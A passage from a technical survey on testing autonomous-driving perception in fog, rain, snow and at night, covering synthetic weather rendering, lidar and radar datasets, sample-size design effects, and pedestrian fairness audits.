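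The tester also needs a reference model trained on the bad condition, and should train each model several times with different random seeds. To compute confidence intervals, the tester should resample whole drives instead of single images, so that one truck in ten consecutive frames doesn't count as ten trucks. The tester should also report the number of objects behind every score and the sign of each change in score, so that someone looks for the reason if a detector appears to do better in fog.

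## Weather added by computer and driving simulators

Adding fog or rain to an existing image changes the weather but leaves the street, camera, traffic and labels unchanged. Even in ACDC's pairs, the clear and bad-weather images show different cars and pedestrians. With synthetic weather, the same pedestrians appear in both versions, so a tester can count how many a detector finds in the clear image but misses in the foggy one.

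Pairing also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a detector finds 800 of 1,000 pedestrians in clear images and 740 in the foggy versions, missing 70 that it found in the clear images and finding 10 that it had missed. Recall drops by 6 points, with a standard error of 0.9 points. With two separate samples of 1,000 pedestrians, the standard error would be 1.9 points, and each sample would need more than four times as many pedestrians to match the precision of the pairs.

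With fixed labels, however, a detector can be penalised for missing someone nobody could see. For example, a pedestrian 300 metres away keeps the same bounding box in fog that hides everything beyond 150 metres. The test result also depends on how accurately the computer simulates the weather.

### The fog equation

Fog scatters some of an object's light out of the camera's line of sight, and it scatters daylight from elsewhere into it. Let L be the brightness along the line of sight, A the brightness of the fog itself and β the density of the fog. A thin layer of thickness ds removes βL ds and adds βA ds, so

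dL/ds = β(A − L)

If J is the object's brightness in clear air and d its distance, the solution is the brightness I that the camera records:

I = J t + A(1 − t), where t = exp(−βd)

The transmittance t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. The contrast, or difference in brightness, between two surfaces at the same distance shrinks by the same factor. Halder, Lalonde and de Charette (2019), in *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain*, define visibility as the distance at which 5 per cent of the contrast remains, which gives V = −ln(0.05) ÷ β, or about 3 ÷ β. *Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data for Semantic Dense Foggy Scene* (2018) notes that meteorologists define fog as visibility below 1 kilometre, which means β is above 0.003 per metre.

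The best-known use of the equation is Foggy Cityscapes, from *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017). It adds fog to Cityscapes images in five versions, each with a fixed β. Three values are in common use:

| β (per metre) | Visibility | Light surviving from 50 m | Light surviving from 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | about 600 m | 78% | 61% |
| 0.01 | about 300 m | 61% | 37% |
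| 0.02 | about 150 m | 37% | 14% |

For example, a pedestrian in a coat of brightness 40 stands in front of a wall of brightness 120, both about 50 metres away, in fog of brightness 200. At β = 0.02, the coat appears as 141 and the wall as 171, which shrinks the difference from 80 to about 29.

Visibility figures from different papers may not be comparable. *Robust Object Detection in Challenging Weather Conditions*, by Gupta, Kotlyar and colleagues, uses β = 3.912 ÷ V, which corresponds to a contrast threshold of 2 per cent. By that formula, the densest fog in the table has a visibility of 196 metres instead of 150.

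The equation also needs the distance of every pixel, which for Cityscapes is estimated from pairs of images taken side by side. If the edge of a pedestrian 50 metres away is estimated to be at 30 metres, t is 0.55 there instead of 0.37, and the pedestrian gets a rim of thinner fog that real fog would not produce. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) reports artefacts from imperfect depth in Foggy Cityscapes. It avoids them by adding fog to computer-generated streets, where every distance is known exactly, but then the streets are artificial as well as the fog.

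### Corruption benchmarks

Corruption benchmarks apply a fixed set of corruptions to ordinary images and don't need depth data. Michaelis and colleagues established the standard approach for driving in 2019, ranking detectors by their average score across all corruption types and severities.

Only four of the 15 corruptions concern weather or light (snow, frost, fog and brightness). The others are kinds of noise, blur and digital damage such as heavy compression. Suppose detector A scores 0.30 on the four weather and light corruptions and 0.20 on the other eleven, while detector B scores 0.20 and 0.25. B has the higher average over all 15, 0.237 against 0.227, although A is much better in the simulated weather. The simulated fog is only a cloudy texture laid over the image, equally thick on near and distant objects.

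Severity levels are settings in an image-processing procedure and have no physical unit. For pixelation at severity s, *Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) shrinks the image by a factor of 2^s in each direction and enlarges it again. Severity 3 therefore leaves a pedestrian 40 pixels tall with 5 pixels of vertical detail. The paper used general photographs to test detectors that find objects named in a text prompt, and scores began to fall at around severity 3.

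On pixelated images, versions of the YOLO-World detector kept 14 to 27 per cent of their score on clean images, and the best version of another detector, GLEE, kept 88 per cent. Detectors with similar image networks usually kept similar shares, even when the rest of their design differed.

Robustness scores also depend on the choice of images, because all the detectors coped better with large objects and with images containing only one or two objects. Pathak and colleagues warn that ODinW-13, a collection of test sets, can make detectors look robust because only about 10 per cent of its objects are smaller than 32 × 32 pixels, against 42 per cent in COCO. Distant pedestrians are small, so robustness scores from other kinds of photographs may be too high for driving.

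### How researchers render rain

Rain is harder to add than fog because nearby drops are visible one by one. Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020), in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, treat near and far drops separately. Drops too distant to fill a pixel act like fog, with a transmittance of

t = exp(−0.312 R^0.67 d)

where R is the rainfall in millimetres per hour and d has to be in kilometres for the values to make sense. At 100 mm per hour, 71 per cent of the light from 50 metres away survives, so this part of the rain is about as dense as fog with a visibility of 440 metres.

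A particle simulator calculates where each of the nearer drops falls while the shutter is open. The program picks a matching streak from a library of 20 computer-rendered shapes with ten oscillations each and bends it to fit the drop's path. Because a drop gathers light from a 165-degree field of view, the program lights the streak with an estimate of the surroundings. It then blurs the streak if it is out of focus.

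This method controls the amount of rain precisely but leaves the road dry. As an alternative, the researchers trained CycleGAN, a network that learns to translate one kind of image into another without matched pairs, on clear and rainy images from nuScenes. It makes roads look wet and skies gloomy, but it gives no control over the amount of rain and sometimes adds false details, such as the reflection of a pole that isn't there. The third method combines the two by translating the image first and then adding simulated rain streaks.

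### Losses in synthetic and real rain

Tremblay and colleagues summarise the losses as about 15 per cent for object detection, 60 per cent for segmentation and a sixfold rise in depth estimation error. Losses varied widely between models. At 200 mm per hour, the six detectors lost between 12 and 30 per cent, while one segmentation network, ESPNet, lost 85 per cent and fell from the top three in clear weather to last place. Depth error tripled with simulated streaks alone and nearly doubled again when image translation was added. Rain that heavy is rare. Halder and colleagues class anything above 50 mm per hour as heavy and say that, outside the tropics, 200 mm per hour usually lasts only a few minutes.

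The researchers also tested one network per task on real rain from nuScenes:

| Task | Summary for synthetic rain | Clear nuScenes images | Rainy nuScenes images | Change in real rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (mAP) | about 15% lower | 32.5 | 16.3 | 50% lower |
| Segmentation (AP) | about 60% lower | 40.8 | 18.7 | 54% lower |
| Depth (squared error) | up to 6 times higher | 2.96 | 3.53 | 1.2 times higher |

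Another table in the same paper gives the detection scores as 24.7 and 11.1, which would be a loss of 55 per cent. With either set of scores, the real loss in detection was over three times the synthetic one, while the rise in depth error was far smaller.

The two sets of results come partly from different datasets and networks, but the mismatch remains when the dataset and network are the same. On nuScenes images with synthetic rain, the same detector lost 41 per cent at 200 mm per hour with streaks alone, and 78 per cent at 100 mm per hour with the combined method. The loss in real rain was 50 per cent, so a tester could have predicted a loss well above or below the real one, depending on the method and rainfall chosen. Depth error was 8.9 under the combined method at 100 mm per hour, compared with 3.5 in real rain.

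One reason is that the real images show dark skies and blurred drops on the lens but no falling rain. The streak simulator produces neither the dark skies nor the drops. The real sample is also small. The 609 rainy images for detection and depth come from 15 scenes, and the segmentation score is based on 25 clear and 25 rainy images.

Training on synthetic rain helped detectors in real rain. The table compares detectors after further training on 1,000 images with each kind of rain. The realism column shows how realistic 67 people found the rain images on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. They rated real photographs 0.77.

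| Further training | Realism | Clear mAP | Real-rain mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32.5 | 16.3 |
| Simulated streaks | 0.44 | 33.5 | 19.7 |
| Image translation | 0.68 | 32.3 | 18.1 |
| Both | 0.52 | 30.6 | 19.7 |

The kind of rain that people found most realistic helped the detector least. Looking realistic is therefore poor evidence that synthetic images are useful for training. Some of the gain may have come from the 1,000 images themselves, which the detector had not seen before, rather than the added rain. Further training on the same images without rain would have separated the two effects.

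### Simulated drives

A driving simulator builds the whole scene, so testers can choose the traffic as well as the weather. For *SHIFT*, Sun, Segu and colleagues used the CARLA simulator to record 4,850 drives in eight places, with every frame labelled for tasks from detection to depth estimation. They chose the time of day, the weather and the numbers of vehicles and pedestrians independently, so night streets are no emptier on average than daytime ones. This removes a major confounder found in BDD100K.

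They trained networks on clear daytime drives and tested them in other conditions. These are scores for a Faster R-CNN detector and a DRN-D segmentation network:

| Condition | Detection (mAP) | Segmentation (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 46.9 | 83.6 |
| Overcast | 41.1 | 79.4 |
| Rain | 41.3 | 54.6 |
| Fog | 21.0 | 62.4 |
| Dawn or dusk | 37.3 | 60.8 |
| Night | 15.4 | 42.8 |

The detector does as well in rain as under an overcast sky. In SHIFT, rain always comes with heavy cloud, so the detector's whole drop in performance in rain could be due to the duller light. Rain hurts segmentation much more, partly because the network labels a quarter of the rainy sky as buildings. A single figure for the effect of rain would hide this difference between tasks.

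In 600 of the drives, conditions change gradually, for example from day to night and back, over 20 seconds to 33 minutes. Sun and colleagues used these drives to test a method that keeps adjusting the network to incoming images without labels. By nightfall, the network had become better at night and worse by day, and its daytime score did not recover when daylight returned. A car that adapted itself in this way could perform worse in daylight after a night drive than before it, a risk that separate day and night test sets would not reveal.

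### Choosing synthetic images by similarity

*A-BDD* (Assion, Gressner and colleagues, 2024) adds synthetic weather to 1,820 real daytime images from BDD100K. It applies seven effects at five strengths, giving 35 versions of each image. The effects include fog, sun glare, rain streaks, puddles and a mixture of rain effects with drops on the lens. Some of the resulting sets may be more useful for training than others.

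The researchers tried to answer it with measures of similarity between sets of images. The better known is the Fréchet Inception distance (FID). A pretrained network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the FID compares the means μ and covariances Σ of these lists between two sets:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A low FID means the network responds similarly to the two sets. The second measure, CMMD, uses a different network and needs fewer images.

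Assion and colleagues then fine-tuned a segmentation network on each set in turn and tested it on ACDC's real rain images. Sets with a lower FID to those images tended to produce higher scores (correlation −0.77). The correlation for CMMD was weaker, at −0.53. They conclude that such measures, particularly FID, can predict well how useful synthetic data will be.

Their published scores support a narrower conclusion, that FID can apparently identify synthetic weather so strong that it ruins the images but doesn't help to choose among the rest. Six of the 35 sets, the three strongest levels each of dense fog and the rain mixture, have the highest FIDs, and all six scored below the untrained baseline. For the other 29 sets, the correlation is about −0.03. The set with the lowest FID, heavy puddles, scored 50.8, almost the same as the baseline of 50.7.

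The best set, with light rain streaks, reached 52.1, recovering 1.4 of the 10.8 points that the network loses between BDD100K and ACDC's rain. All five rain-streak sets scored at least 51.4, so the gain is probably not due to chance. It is likely to be somewhat too high, though, because the researchers chose the best of 30 training epochs for each set using the same ACDC images on which they reported the score. Adding sun glare also raised the score in rain by up to 0.6 points, which suggests that the selection or the extra training accounts for part of the gains.

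### Does synthetic weather predict real performance?

Synthetic tests could predict how models rank, how much performance they lose, or how much a training method helps, and the evidence differs for each.

Sun and colleagues report that three detectors ranked in compatible orders on SHIFT and BDD100K, as did three segmentation networks. The result is encouraging but weak evidence, since two random orderings of three models agree one time in six.

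They also compared three ways of estimating a segmentation network's confidence. Averaged over all the shifted conditions, the methods ranked the same in both datasets, but in rain the rankings differed. In simulated rain, the network's ordinary confidence values had the highest calibration error, 64.3 per cent against 10.0 and 8.9 for the two more elaborate methods, so a developer relying on the simulator would have rejected them. In BDD100K's real rain, they had the lowest error, 7.7 per cent against 11.4 and 11.8.

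Pathak and colleagues provide a comparison for fog. They adapted GLIP, a detector that takes text prompts, to BDD100K in five ways and tested each version on Foggy Cityscapes and on DAWN, a set of real images of fog, rain, snow and sandstorms. These are the mAP scores:

| Version of GLIP | Foggy Cityscapes (synthetic) | DAWN fog (real) |
|---|---|---|
| Not adapted | 21.4 | 32.6 |
| Whole network retrained | 26.9 | 31.6 |
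| Only the part that combines image and text | 26.6 | 30.0 |
| Small added module, TK0 | 25.5 | 35.3 |
| Small added module, NN | 25.8 | 33.3 |
| Both modules | 28.2 | 34.0 |

All five adaptations improve the detector in synthetic fog, but two of them make it worse in real fog. The rank correlation between the columns is −0.14, so an adaptation's rank in synthetic fog does not predict its rank in real fog. The difference between synthetic and real fog may not be the only cause, because Foggy Cityscapes shows streets from a car, much like the BDD100K images used for training, while DAWN's images come from the web. Scores on clear Cityscapes images would show how much of the improvement on Foggy Cityscapes is unrelated to fog.

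The size of a loss transfers even less reliably, because it depends on the simulator. In BDD100K's real images, the DRN-D network loses 22 per cent of its daytime mIoU in rain and 57 per cent at night. The losses for rain and night are 35 and 49 per cent in SHIFT, but 11 and 7 per cent in VIPER, a dataset recorded from a video game. Night is worse than rain in SHIFT, as it is in BDD100K, but rain is worse in VIPER.

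For training, Gupta and colleagues compared real and synthetic weather directly. They trained a YOLOv5 detector on BDD100K images without rain, snow or fog, and then with bad-weather images of four kinds added. "Formula" stands for weather drawn with equations such as the one for fog, and "style transfer" for a method that copies the look of a weather photograph onto another image. The table gives mAP on DAWN, in per cent:

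| Added to the training images | Fog | Rain | Snow | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.9 | 50.6 | 48.7 | 50.4 |
| Real bad weather | 52.3 | 47.4 | 50.9 | 50.2 |
| Formula | 51.5 | 50.7 | 49.6 | 50.6 |
| CycleGAN | 50.8 | 49.5 | 48.8 | 49.7 |
| Style transfer | 52.1 | 51.2 | 49.8 | 51.0 |

Real weather gives the highest scores in fog and snow but the lowest in rain, and style transfer has the best mean, so the results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that real weather works best. The means differ by only 1.3 points and each detector was trained once, so the order could easily change in a second run. Ordinary changes to colour and sharpness, combined with blending pairs of images, raised the mean for the detector trained without bad-weather images from 48.5 to 50.4, more than any kind of added weather did.

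Newer image generators can redraw a scene in another season or at another hour, but training on better images doesn't necessarily improve a detector. When Li and colleagues added generated images to a plain detector's training data, for example, its score on the Diverse Weather Dataset barely rose. Generators can also remove or add objects, which makes the labels carried over from the original images wrong. For each method and kind of weather, Gupta and colleagues rechecked the labels of 1,500 altered images by hand and kept about 1,000.

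Synthetic weather seems useful for finding weaknesses and modestly useful for training. It is not reliable enough for choosing between similar models or estimating how much performance a car will lose in rain.

ACDC would allow a more direct test of the agreement. A tester could add synthetic fog to its clear images, run ten or more models on these and on the real foggy images of the same places, and compare the models' rankings and losses between the two sets. The camera and streets would be nearly the same in both sets, but the traffic and the glass in front of the camera would still differ.

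### What synthetic weather leaves out

Each method imitates only part of the weather:

| Method | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Foggy Cityscapes | Fog that thickens with distance | Patchy fog, dull skies, halos around lamps |
| Simulated rain streaks | Falling drops, haze from distant drops | Wet roads, reflections, clouds, drops on the lens |
| CycleGAN rain | Wet roads, reflections, gloom | Visible falling rain, control over its amount |
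| A-BDD | Streaks, puddles, reflections, drops on the lens, fog, glare | Snow, bad weather at night |

None of these methods adds the spray from lorries on wet motorways, which can hide a car completely for a few seconds. They also leave out wipers crossing the view and dirt building up on the lens.

People also behave differently in bad weather. In real rain, pedestrians put up umbrellas and hoods, which change their outline, and some run. Drivers slow down and turn on their headlights, and fewer people cycle. An image edited to add rain still shows people dressed for dry weather. Simulators could change clothing and behaviour along with the weather, but in SHIFT the number of people on the street doesn't depend on the rain.

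The experiment holds behaviour fixed to isolate the optical effect of the weather. The total effect on a car in service also includes umbrellas, spray and emptier pavements, and may be larger or smaller. If a detector loses 5 points of recall when rain is drawn over a dry street, and another 5 because half the pedestrians are under umbrellas, the synthetic test measures only the first 5.

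## Lidar, radar and combined sensors in fog, rain and snow

Lidar and radar give a car other information when the camera image degrades. But weather affects them too, to different degrees, so testing a multi-sensor car requires simultaneous recordings from all its sensors.

### What fog and snow do to a lidar pulse

A lidar times a pulse of infrared light on its way to an object and back, so fog weakens the pulse in both directions. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, simulate this with

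received power ∝ emitted power × exp(−2αR)

where R is the distance and α the density of the fog, which plays the same role as β in the camera equation. In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, α is 0.06 per metre. If a car is 25 metres away, 22 per cent of its light reaches a camera, but the lidar echo has only 5 per cent of its clear-air strength. At 50 metres, the figures are 5 and 0.25 per cent.

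The droplets also reflect part of the pulse back. If this echo is stronger than the one from the car, the lidar reports a false point in the air between itself and the car instead of one on the car. *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2019) found that lidar range fell to about 25 metres in a fog chamber with visibility below 50 metres.

Some lidars report both the strongest and the last echo, and the last one may come from a car behind the fog. *Fog-FWL* (2026) provides the full waveform of the returning light, so software can search it for weak reflections from hidden objects. It does not yet include natural fog.

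Snow and sleet can also cover the sensors. Paek, Kong and Wijaya (2022) report in *K-Radar* that five minutes of driving in heavy snow covered the front of their lidar and the lens of their front camera. Sleet froze into a layer of frost on the lidar, while raindrops slid off. A wiper or heater might prevent much of this buildup, so results from an unprotected lidar may not apply to a protected one.

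### Why radar loses less but shows less detail

Car radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, roughly a hundred times the size of the largest fog droplets, so fog barely weakens them. Lidar light has a wavelength of about a thousandth of a millimetre, similar to the size of the smallest droplets, which scatter it strongly. Raindrops are much closer in size to the radar wavelength, so heavy rain weakens radar somewhat.

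Radar's drawback is that it captures less detail than lidar. K-Radar's radar has an angular resolution of 1 degree, or 87 centimetres at 50 metres, which is wider than a pedestrian. The lidar's horizontal resolution is 0.18 degrees, or 16 centimetres at the same distance. Paek and colleagues reported that the best radar-only detector at the time scored 4.9 per cent mAP on nuScenes, compared with 69.7 per cent for the best lidar detector.

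Part of that gap comes from processing, because most radars output only the strongest echoes, as a sparse cloud of points. *Rethinking Radar 3D Perception* (2026) used the full signal instead. Average precision stayed at about 49 with ordinary training, but rose to 55.9 when the network first learned to fill in hidden parts of the radar signal.

### Datasets with several sensors

| Dataset | Main sensors | Size | Bad weather |
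|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing Through Fog | Cameras (including thermal), lidar, radar | about 12,000 labelled road frames | Fog, rain, snow |
| RADIATE | Radar, stereo camera, lidar | 3 labelled hours | Fog, rain, snow |
| K-Radar | Radar that also measures height, lidar, cameras | 35,000 frames in 58 drives | Fog, rain, sleet, snow |
| Boreas | Radar, lidar, camera | 44 drives | Rain, snow |
| FogDrive | Simulated cameras, lidar, radar | 133,000 frames in 666 scenes | Three densities of fog |

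*RADIATE* (Sheeny, De Pellegrin and colleagues, 2020) labelled more than 200,000 road users. The number of drives for *Boreas* comes from *PhyMo* (2026). *Boreas Road Trip* (Lisus, Papais and colleagues, 2026), the successor to *Boreas*, adds 60 drives on nine routes, but its benchmarks test how well a car tracks its own position, not how well it detects objects.

Seeing Through Fog and K-Radar define their weather labels differently. For Seeing Through Fog, people judged visibility by eye and labelled fog as light below 1 kilometre and dense below 100 metres. They labelled foggy scenes with rain or snow as rainy or snowy, so those slices also contain some fog. K-Radar has one weather label per drive. Snow is heavy if more than 1 centimetre falls per hour. Fog means only that distant objects are dimly visible, with no threshold in metres.

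K-Radar also has a serious confounder. All 19 drives in normal weather took place in the city of Daejeon, and all 37 drives in fog, rain, sleet or snow took place in Gangwon, a snowier province. Any comparison between normal and bad weather therefore also compares two places.

### Each sensor on its own

Paek and colleagues trained a radar detector and a lidar detector of similar design. These are their average precision scores for cars, judged from above with an IoU threshold of 0.3:

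| Condition | Drives | Radar | Lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 19 | 58.5 | 56.6 |
| Fog | 6 | 76.2 | 52.0 |
| Rain | 8 | 58.4 | 57.8 |
| Sleet | 12 | 60.3 | 23.1 |
| Light snow | 4 | 57.6 | 51.6 |
| Heavy snow | 7 | 56.6 | 30.8 |

The lidar does badly in sleet and heavy snow, the two conditions that covered the sensor, and about as well in rain as in normal weather. Paek and colleagues' conclusion that bad weather hardly affects the radar holds when bounding boxes are judged only from above. When height also counts, the radar's score falls from 49.9 in normal weather to 41.5 in sleet.

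Fog can't have raised the radar's score by 17.7 points, so the foggy scenes were presumably easier. All six foggy drives were in daylight, on mountain roads or beside the road, while the normal ones include alleys full of parked cars. If the scenes were easier for the lidar by the same amount, fog lowered its score by about 22 points instead of the 4.6 in the table.

Bijelic and colleagues tested cameras too. They trained every detector in the table on clear weather, including clear nights, and tested it on recordings from other places. The scores are average precision for cars of moderate difficulty:

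| Input | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 75.8 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 74.4 |
| Lidar | 57.3 | 54.8 | 25.2 | 52.3 |
| Radar | 8.5 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
| All sensors, joined at the end | 78.0 | 78.7 | 68.5 | 75.3 |
| All sensors, weighted by content | 85.6 | 88.0 | 81.5 | 83.7 |

"All sensors" includes a gated camera, which emits a laser flash and opens its shutter after a short delay to exclude light reflected by nearby fog. The radar scores are far below those in K-Radar, partly because this radar reported at most 100 points and no height.

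In dense fog, the ordinary combination of camera and lidar scores nearly 10 points lower than the camera alone. It learned in clear weather that the two sensors' readings match, which is no longer true in fog.

The weighted version uses entropy to measure how varied the data are in each small patch. Entropy is −Σ p log p, where p is the share of pixels with a given value. A blank grey patch has low entropy, and the network can learn to give it less weight. Using entropy added 2.6 points in dense fog and 2.2 in clear weather over the same network without it, averaged over easy, moderate and hard cars, so most of the benefit is not specific to fog.

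### Whether combining sensors helps when one fails

Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, tested this directly on K-Radar by grouping drives according to the state of the camera image. In 21 drives the image is clear, in 28 the weather partly obscures it, and in 9 it shows no objects at all. They added a camera to two existing detectors that combine lidar and radar. The table gives average precision for cars, judged from above at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

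| Detector | Clear image | Partly obscured | Fully obscured |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR, lidar and radar | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| L4DR with camera | 81.5 | 77.5 | 55.6 |
| L4DR with camera and reliability map | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |
| 3D-LRF, lidar and radar | 68.8 | 73.0 | 38.8 |
| 3D-LRF with camera | 69.8 | 68.8 | 25.4 |
| 3D-LRF with camera and reliability map | 72.2 | 74.5 | 38.4 |

Simply adding the camera improves detection when the image is clear but worsens it by up to 13.4 points when the image is obscured. The reliability map largely solves this problem. To train it, Park and colleagues labelled whole images as clean, mixed or fully obscured, and trained the network to compare camera data with data from the other sensors at the same spot. The network then weakens the camera signal wherever it predicts that the image is unreliable. On a fully obscured image, a detector does best by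 ignoring the camera, and both detectors come close to that.

Without direct training, the map lowered L4DR's overall score. The model scored 76.4 when it learned the map from detection errors alone, compared with 78.6 with no map.

A sensor can still be useful in weather that degrades its data. When Park and colleagues added lidar to CRN, a detector that combines camera and radar, its score rose by 31.2 points in normal weather, 11.9 in sleet and 8.7 in heavy snow, even though K-Radar's lidar performs worst in sleet and heavy snow.

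FogDrive tests the same question in simulated fog, with identical traffic at every density. A camera detector trained on clear images had a mAP50 of 69.2 on clear images and 27.2 in the densest fog. Training it on the densest fog raised its score there to 64.7. Panwar and colleagues also trained a lidar detector and a camera-lidar detector to predict three-dimensional boxes, using the same mix of fog densities for both. The lidar detector scored higher at every density, with 75.8 against 72.4 in the densest fog, but the two detectors differ in design as well as sensors.

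In a separate experiment, adding radar to the camera-lidar detector raised its score by 0.8 to 1.3 points. This is weak evidence for radar, because the version with radar also had more training and each version was trained only once. The simulated radar covers only the area in front of the car, which contains 43 per cent of the labelled vehicles within range. It is also designed to be unaffected by fog, so the experiment can't show how real radar behaves.

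### Models that answer questions about the scene

*ObsDriveBench* tests models that take images and text. It has more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions about some 1,300 K-Radar test frames, and the model receives the camera image together with overhead pictures of the lidar and radar data. Some questions ask how well a given sensor shows an object: fully, partly or not at all. Others concern positions and movements, or the safest action. These are the average scores in per cent:

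| Model | What the sensors show | Positions and movements | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.9 | 61.0 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.7 | 88.0 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.7 | 48.9 | 67.5 |
| ObsDrive | 65.3 | 83.9 | 86.4 |

ObsDrive is Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on the benchmark's training questions. Gemini's score may be too high because the researchers used Gemini to refine the questions and visibility labels before people checked the questions.

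Most models are better at choosing when to be cautious than at identifying the risk. Gemini chose the right cautious action 99.8 per cent of the time, but identified the main risk in only 68.3 per cent of cases.

The researchers conclude that most models judge visibility best in normal weather, but their table does not support this. One model's row of weather scores was obviously copied from another's. Seven of the ten other models not trained on the benchmark score highest in some kind of bad weather. GPT-5, for example, scores 39.6 in normal weather and 53.6 in sleet. The correct answers probably change with the weather, since more objects are hidden in sleet. A model that tends to answer "not at all" would then score higher in sleet without understanding the scene any better.

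Extra sensors help some of these models. Adding lidar and radar to the camera input raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on positions and movements by 4.5 points. On real nuScenes scenes from another benchmark, adding lidar raised the same model's accuracy from 64.2 to 73.0 per cent at night and from 55.9 to 62.9 per cent in rain. DriveLMM-o1, a driving model trained only on camera images, did not improve with lidar in either condition.

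### Why the number of drives matters more than the number of frames

All these tests use frames from continuous drives. As with the trucks in ACDC, such frames are not independent trials.

Suppose each frame's score has variance σ², and the scores of any two frames from the same drive have correlation r. The sum of m such scores has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ², so their mean has variance

(σ² ÷ m) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

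The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of frames by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent frames that would give the same precision.

In nuScenes, each scene lasts 20 seconds and has about 40 labelled frames, according to the counts in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026). The validation set has 150 scenes, but only 15 of them are at night, as *See through the Dark* (2025) reports. That makes about 600 night frames:

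| Correlation r | Design effect | Effective number of frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 600 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 122 |
| 0.5 | 20.5 | 29 |
| 0.9 | 36.1 | 17 |

If a detector misses at least one pedestrian in 30 per cent of these frames, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about ±4 points if all 600 frames were independent, but it is about ±17 points with r = 0.5. Labelling twice as many frames in the same scenes would raise the effective number of frames only from 29.3 to 29.6, while recording 15 more night scenes would double it. If the car recorded several scenes on the same evening, the scenes aren't fully independent either.

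The nuScenes test set has no public weather or lighting labels, according to *Robust Monocular Depth Estimation under Challenging Conditions* (2023), so researchers can't simply use it to get more night scenes. The nuScenes-C benchmark applies eight kinds of synthetic damage at three strengths to the validation set, but all 24 versions show the same 150 scenes.

Similar frames cause a second problem if they appear in both training and test data. *Rethinking Radar 3D Perception* notes that K-Radar's official split cuts drives into pieces and puts pieces of the same drive in both sets. ObsDriveBench uses that split, and Park and colleagues, who follow K-Radar's evaluation procedure, probably do too. Their scores may therefore overstate performance on unfamiliar roads. In *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024), researchers added such overlap to a clean split in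 steps, and each of the first two steps raised mAP by more than 12 per cent.

Bijelic and colleagues did more to avoid both problems. They labelled only every hundredth frame, or one every 10 seconds, and assigned each recording and its location to a single split of the data.

### Objects that no labeller could find

K-Radar's labellers drew boxes in the lidar point cloud. When weather had removed an object from the lidar data, they used the radar picture and a dashcam video. Objects invisible in all three have no box, which can inflate recall, as XWOD's labelling rule does.

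For example, suppose there are 100 cars within range in heavy snow and the labellers can find 80. A detector finds 60 of those and 3 of the other 20. Its measured recall is 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75, but its true recall is 0.63, and the 3 unlabelled cars it found count as false alarms.

Labelling can also favour one sensor over another. In heavy snow, a car that only the radar detected can still get a box, but a car that the radar missed is less likely to get one if snow covers the lidar. This may partly explain the radar's steady scores in K-Radar. RADIATE carries a similar risk because, according to *All-Weather Object Recognition Using Radar and Infrared Sensing* (2020), radar was the main sensor used for its labels.

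FogDrive takes its boxes from the simulator, so they are the same in clear air and in fog. But a vehicle gets a box only if a fog-free lidar records at least five points on it, and about 12 per cent of vehicles, nearly all of them distant, have no box. On real roads, testers could put satellite positioning receivers in the target cars, or map parked cars in clear weather shortly before it snows.

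## Audits of which pedestrians are missed by day, at night and in rain

The scores so far treat pedestrians as a single class. A detector that misses 20 per cent of people at night might miss adults and children equally often, or most children and few adults. To find out, researchers add personal attributes such as age to the labels of existing datasets and score each group separately. The two best-known audits have different results on skin tone, even though they share some labels.

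### Equal miss rates as a test of fairness

Group fairness means that a model works equally well for different groups of people by some stated measure. For pedestrian detectors, the usual measure is the miss rate, and the gap between two groups is the equal opportunity difference (EOD):

EOD = miss rate of group A − miss rate of group B

If a detector misses 60 of 200 children and 200 of 1,000 adults, the miss rates are 30 and 20 per cent, and the equal opportunity difference (EOD) is 10 percentage points. Papers subtract the two rates in different orders, so readers need each paper's definition to interpret the sign.

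Some fairness measures also compare false positives between groups. A pedestrian detector's false positives can't be grouped this way, because a false alarm on a lamp post involves no person and therefore no age, sex or skin tone. For this reason, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, rule out the average odds difference, which needs a false positive rate for each group. They use the EOD because it needs only the people whom the detector found or missed.

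The miss rate depends on the confidence cut-off. In the same paper, the detector Cascade R-CNN missed 1.2 per cent of pedestrians with no cut-off and 10.8 per cent with a cut-off of 0.75. Another detector, ALFNet, went from missing 7 per cent to missing 61 per cent. The gap in miss rate between two groups of pedestrians can also change with the cut-off, so the results of an audit that uses only one cut-off may not apply at others.

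### Skin-tone labels for BDD100K

*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) tested whether detectors work equally well for people with lighter and darker skin. It used the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types by how easily it burns in the sun. The lighter group was types 1 to 3, and the darker group was types 4 to 6.

They first tried to label people of every size in BDD100K, but the same annotator often labelled the same small image differently on different occasions. So they kept only people whose bounding box covers at least 10,000 pixels, for example 65 pixels wide and 155 high. This left 4,979 people in the training set and 487 in the validation set. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues, 2023) counts about 110,000 pedestrians and riders in these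 two sets, so the audit covers at most 5 per cent of them, mostly people close to the car.

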